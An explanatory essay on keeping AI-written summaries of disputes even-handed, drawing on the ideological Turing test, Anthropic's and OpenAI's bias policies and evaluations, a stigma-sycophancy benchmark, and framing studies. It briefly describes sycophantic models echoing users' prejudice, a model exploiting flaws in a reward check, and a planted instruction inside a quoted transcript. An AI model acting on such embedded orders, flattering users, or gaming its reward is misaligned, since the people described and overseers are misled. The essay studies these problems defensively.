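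An even-handed summary can give one person more space than the other. Asha made more points than Ben, so a fair summary will probably spend more words on her. A summary with a neutral tone can still favour one side, as "Asha opposes the lane" does by calmly adopting Ben's version. Even-handedness also means applying the same scepticism to both people's claims, without assuming they are equally true. If Ben says the plan removes four bays and Asha says it removes twelve, the summarizer should compare both figures with the plan, and at least one will be wrong.

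### The ideological Turing test

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to test whether people understand their opponents. He adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Caplan's ideological version, someone describes a view they don't hold, and people who do hold it try to tell that description from their own. The description passes if they can't. Yeomans's imitation game about ObamaCare was a test of this kind.

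Suppose 20 supporters of bike lanes each read two statements, one by a real supporter and one by a model, and try to pick out the model's. If they were only guessing, about ten would be right, and 15 or more would be right only about 2 percent of the time. So 15 correct answers would be good evidence that the model had failed to write like a real supporter. With only four readers, all four would guess correctly one time in 16, so a panel that small would provide little evidence either way.

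The test guards well against caricature because people quickly notice when someone describes their side in the other side's vocabulary. But it measures whether a description fits a type of person, while a summarizer has to describe a particular person. A model might write on Asha's behalf, "The people who design these lanes never have to drive a parent to the clinic." Opponents of bike lanes might all believe one of them wrote that. It would still misrepresent Asha, who isn't against the lane and said nothing about its designers. Plausible details that nobody stated can even help a description pass the test, though they would be errors in meeting minutes.

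People with unusual views have the opposite problem. Elena, the only resident at the second meeting to mention ambulances, opposes the lane for a reason that other opponents may never have considered. A panel of opponents might reject an accurate account of her view as a fake because none of them would say it. If only Elena holds that view, she is the only possible panelist, and the test becomes asking her whether the description is right and comparing it with her quotations. Caplan's test is therefore much better for checking a description of what opponents of bike lanes think in general than a description of what Elena said.

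### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses the test as a goal. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company asks Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. Claude should also

- stay factually accurate and comprehensive on any topic
- represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus
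- prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones
- avoid unsolicited opinions, judgement and persuasion.

This list is mainly about party politics, and Anthropic published it while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Most of it also applies to a neighbourhood dispute. For example, "kill the lane" is a loaded term even though no political party uses it.

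The list applies to Anthropic's own platforms. Companies that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy, so someone who buys a meeting summarizer can't assume it follows these standards. The list is subordinate to *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants and which the company calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance consistent with the constitution, and concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it.

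OpenAI sets out its standards in a document called the Model Spec. The February 2025 version included the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists as user-level in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, that version also barred models from steering people through selective emphasis or omission, and described refusing to discuss a topic as a form of agenda. The rule on omission matters for summaries because a model can favour Ben without writing anything false by leaving out Asha's denial.

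"User-level" is a rank in the order of priority among instructions. In the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), root rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user, in that order. Guidelines come last, and context can override them without an explicit instruction. A user can explicitly override a user-level default, so under the February rules Ben could ask for the strongest case against Asha and get it. That is reasonable if he is preparing a speech, but not if he circulates the text as minutes.

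Instructions in text that a user quotes have no authority by default. If Ben had said at the meeting, "Whoever writes this up, put Asha down as a no," a model given the transcript as a quotation should treat the line as a record of what Ben said, not as an order. Unquoted instructions from the user do have authority, so pasting in a transcript without marking where it starts and ends makes it harder for the model to tell the user's instructions from those in the transcript.

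In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. The ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged, and users can still override user-level principles.

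Mowshowitz quotes a new passage from OpenAI that would make a good rule for summarizers. OpenAI writes that a model may help a user reflect, but should not act as though the user has already made a decision that the model only expects. The passage is about the person using the model, but Carla deserves the same care when someone else is using it. Even if a model expects a traffic count to turn her against the lane, it would be wrong to record her as an opponent now.

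### How the two companies test for bias

Both companies published automated tests in late 2025. The basic method is to compare answers to the same request made from opposing political positions.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, five on each of 100 topics | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics |
| How the prompts differ | Neutral, mildly liberal or conservative, and emotionally charged liberal or conservative | Two opposing political perspectives |
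| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main score | Bias from 0 to 1, lower is better | Even-handedness in percent, higher is better |

Anthropic's test uses paired prompts, such as a request for help defending a Democratic health care policy and a request for help defending a Republican one. The grader checks whether both answers are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal.

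The ranking below them calls for some caution because Anthropic ran its own models with the system prompt (standing instructions a model sees before a conversation) that tells Claude to follow the list above, but ran GPT-5 without one. Anthropic also found that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores. All these models are now more than a year old.

Because a Claude model was grading Claude models, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on the even-handedness of individual pairs 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. Models can share blind spots, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one that GPT-5 had and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't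 do what the user had asked. A grader with this blind spot would also pass a summary that gave Ben's argument in full but only noted, respectfully, that Asha had concerns.

Anthropic also counted how often an answer acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. Acknowledging the other side may improve an essay on abortion, but it can make a description of Asha's position inaccurate. "Asha wants the bays kept, although cyclists' safety matters too" would credit her with a concession she never made. If someone else at the meeting raised cyclists' safety, the summarizer should attribute it to that person.

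OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides bias into five kinds, all of which have close parallels in a dispute between neighbours.

| OpenAI's kind of bias | What the grader looks for | What it could look like in a summary Ben requests |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint | Putting Ben's "safety" argument in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Amplifying the slant of the prompt | "Asha's campaign to kill the lane" |
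| Personal political expression | Presenting an opinion as the model's own | "The lane is overdue" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate perspective or leaving out another, when the user didn't ask for one side | Giving Ben's charge without Asha's denial |
| Political refusal | Declining to engage without a valid reason | Refusing to summarize the meeting because it was heated |

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The models' bias mostly took the form of personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation. A model that states an opinion as its own instead of attributing it to a source makes much the same mistake as a summarizer that states a participant's claim as fact.

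OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few people ask about politics, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles an argument. The effect of wording is more informative, because people in a quarrel tend to write emotionally charged prompts. The models stayed close to objective when prompts were neutral or slightly slanted, but showed moderate bias when prompts were charged. Charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones.

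Neither test gives the model a transcript. The prompts concern positions such as support for a border wall, which millions of people hold in many versions, so a grader has no record of what a particular person said to check an answer against. A model could write equally good essays for and against bike lanes and still wrongly report that Asha opposes the one being debated. Anthropic's test also uses only one short prompt and one answer at a time, mostly on American politics, whereas a mediator has to stay fair over a long exchange.

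An average score can also hide a consistent lean. If 6 percent of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs failed, that would be 81 pairs. The published score would be the same whether about 40 of them favoured each side or all 81 favoured the same one. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that quite different measures might give quite different results.

### When one party asks for the summary

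The person who requests a summary is often one of the people arguing. If Ben asks, "Can you sum up why Asha is trying to kill the lane?", his question contains his version of the dispute.

The closest evidence comes from research on stigma. *SDARE-BENCH* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how eight language models respond when people make demeaning assumptions about others, such as those with a mental illness. It uses 1,138 single-user messages and 1,388 group conversations, each of which has four speakers and eight turns and ends with a request for advice or wording. The researchers removed anything that five filters for harmful content flagged, so the prejudice that remains is usually politely worded. They then trained a classifier on 1,392 responses labelled by experts and used it to judge the rest.

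| Role of the person asking | Responses that expressed stigma |
|---|---|
| Expresses the stigma | 69.0% |
| Backs up someone else's stigma | 63.5% |
| Is the target and shares the stigma | 25.0% |
| Is the target | 12.8% |

Fong and colleagues suggest that this may reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because the messages differed in content as well as in who sent them. When a person's message voices a prejudice, a model may repeat it simply because it is helping with what the person asked, without any tendency to favour the user.

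The group conversations are more like a meeting. In the standard ones that contained stigma, a target and a defender spoke as well as the first speaker, and 79.9 percent of responses expressed stigma. When the researchers replaced both with people who agreed with the first speaker, the rate rose to 97.5 percent. If the same holds for summaries, Asha is at greatest risk when she leaves early and nobody who remains takes her side.

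These models were giving advice, and reporting who said what may be easier to do fairly. None of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, partly because the researchers excluded models that had helped build the test. But all eight expressed stigma at least twice as often in group conversations as in single messages.

A developer could measure the effect on summaries directly by giving a model the same transcript twice, once with a request from Asha and once with a request from Ben. If q is the share of Asha's statements that the summary reports correctly, the advantage she gets from asking is

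advantage = q(Asha asks) − q(Ben asks)

Suppose the model reports both her denial and her objection when she asks, but only the objection when Ben asks. Then q falls from 1 to 0.5, and the advantage is 0.5. An even-handed summarizer's average advantage over many transcripts and speakers should be close to zero. Until a product has passed a test like this, people in a dispute would do well to have someone neutral make the request or agree on its wording together.

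### Changes of framing

Even with a neutral request, a model can change how a text comes across. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, compared summaries of news interviews and product reviews with the originals. Their measure of framing is simple:

framing change = summaries whose sentiment label differs from the original's / all summaries

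On average, the models changed the sentiment in 21.86 percent of cases. Those models were small or old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, so the researchers later tested two newer ones. Qwen3 4B changed the sentiment 45.9 percent of the time on interviews and 27.8 percent on reviews. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 41.9 and 26.5 percent. Interviews may be harder because they mix several people's opinions, as disputes do.

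The rates depend on how GPT-4o-mini labelled the texts. One reviewer objected that many texts make both positive and negative points, but the method gives each text only one label. A review with five compliments and four complaints could count as "positive" and a fair summary of it as "neutral". At least some of the changes are probably small shifts across a boundary between labels.

The measure can also miss a change in framing that doesn't affect sentiment. "Asha wants to protect access to the clinic" and "Asha wants to protect parking" are about equally positive, but the first makes her sound like an advocate for patients and the second like a motorist. A summarizer can instead keep her own words, "the disabled bays outside the clinic".

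Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways of reducing these and other distortions and concluded that targeted interventions can be effective.

### Training for fairness to every side

Anthropic has trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, using a method it calls character training. It writes short first-person descriptions of the traits it wants and uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that come closer to them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to explain different perspectives with nuance instead of defending only one. Anthropic also uses Claude's constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data.

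Anthropic calls character training experimental, and its 2025 results don't compare models trained with and without it. OpenAI's newer models did better than its older ones, but its figures don't identify which change in training was responsible. The traits Anthropic trains for also mainly concern how Claude presents itself, and a model that reveals no leaning of its own can still misdescribe Asha's position.

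A developer who wanted to train a summarizer for disputes could aim at the description more directly by rewarding approval from every side. The Habermas Machine's reward model already predicts how individuals will rank group statements. For summaries, the reward could be the approval of the least satisfied person, minus a penalty for each view credited to someone whose own words don't support it:

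reward = lowest approval − 0.3 × unsupported attributions

The table applies this to three summaries, with invented approval scores from 0 to 1.

| Summary | Asha | Ben | Unsupported attributions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Asha opposes the lane" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.2 |
| "Asha and Ben both want a safe street" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.1 |
| "Asha said she is not against the lane but objects to losing the disabled bays. Ben said she wants to kill it" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

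The penalty makes the faithful summary score higher even though Ben likes it less. Without it, the second summary would score higher, and training would teach the model to please everyone by attributing to them views they never stated. But the penalty works only as well as the check that counts unsupported attributions, and a model under training will tend to exploit whatever errors that check misses.

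Using the lowest approval also gives power to anyone who is hard to please. If Ben rejects every summary that includes Asha's denial, the reward pushes the model to drop it. Asking each person to judge only the description of their own view would weaken that incentive. The penalty would then have to stop the model from flattering each person.

Developers can also train models on pairs of disputes with the sides swapped. In one version, Asha says she is not against the lane and Ben says she wants to kill it. In the other, Ben says he is not against keeping the bays and Asha says he wants to get rid of them. The training penalizes any difference in how accurately the model describes Asha's position in the first version and Ben's in the second. It must also reward accuracy, because a model that misreported both positions equally badly would incur no penalty. Like the training that strengthens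 a model's response to "not", this training could overshoot, for example by teaching the model to add a denial wherever it finds an accusation.

When the sides in a dispute are swapped, a model should treat the people the same way, and its account of the facts should not change. If a traffic count supports Carla's suspicion that the street is busy, it still supports that claim when the other person makes it. Training a model to reverse its conclusions whenever the sides are swapped would teach it to ignore evidence.

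### Does even-handedness create false balance?

Critics of even-handed AI worry about false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as though the evidence were evenly divided. A reader's comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, which discusses the spec's first version from 2024, calls OpenAI's approach "well-intentioned but crude". The commenter accepts that institutions often present both sides to avoid looking biased, but thinks this isn't good enough when the stakes are high. The commenter wants models to be acutely aware of the difference between facts and values instead.

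Much of this objection disappears when the task is to report what people said. Suppose Ben tells the meeting that hardly anyone drives down the street, and a later count finds 4,000 vehicles a day. "Ben said that hardly anyone drives down the street" is still true. A summarizer that wrote it would report his view fairly without endorsing it, and would give readers what they need to judge him. Leaving the remark out would protect readers from a false claim but hide the basis of his argument.

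The reply is weaker when readers use the report to learn about the subject. A councillor who reads Ben's remark without the count may believe it, even if the summarizer carefully attributes it to him. The summarizer can add a separate note that names its source, such as "The council's count recorded 4,000 vehicles a day". If it does this for Ben, it has to check Asha's factual claims too. Whether the bays matter more than a faster lane is a question of values that a count can't settle, so the summarizer should report both answers and leave the choice to the residents.

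It is weaker still when nobody has settled who the participants are. At the street meeting, all four speakers belong in the record. If someone asks a model to summarize "the debate" about whether bike lanes reduce crashes, the model has to decide whose views to include, and giving a lone blogger as much weight as a review of 50 studies would mislead readers even if it described both accurately. Anthropic's standard limits this risk by asking for several perspectives only where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. The model must then judge whether a consensus exists, which is often part of the dispute.
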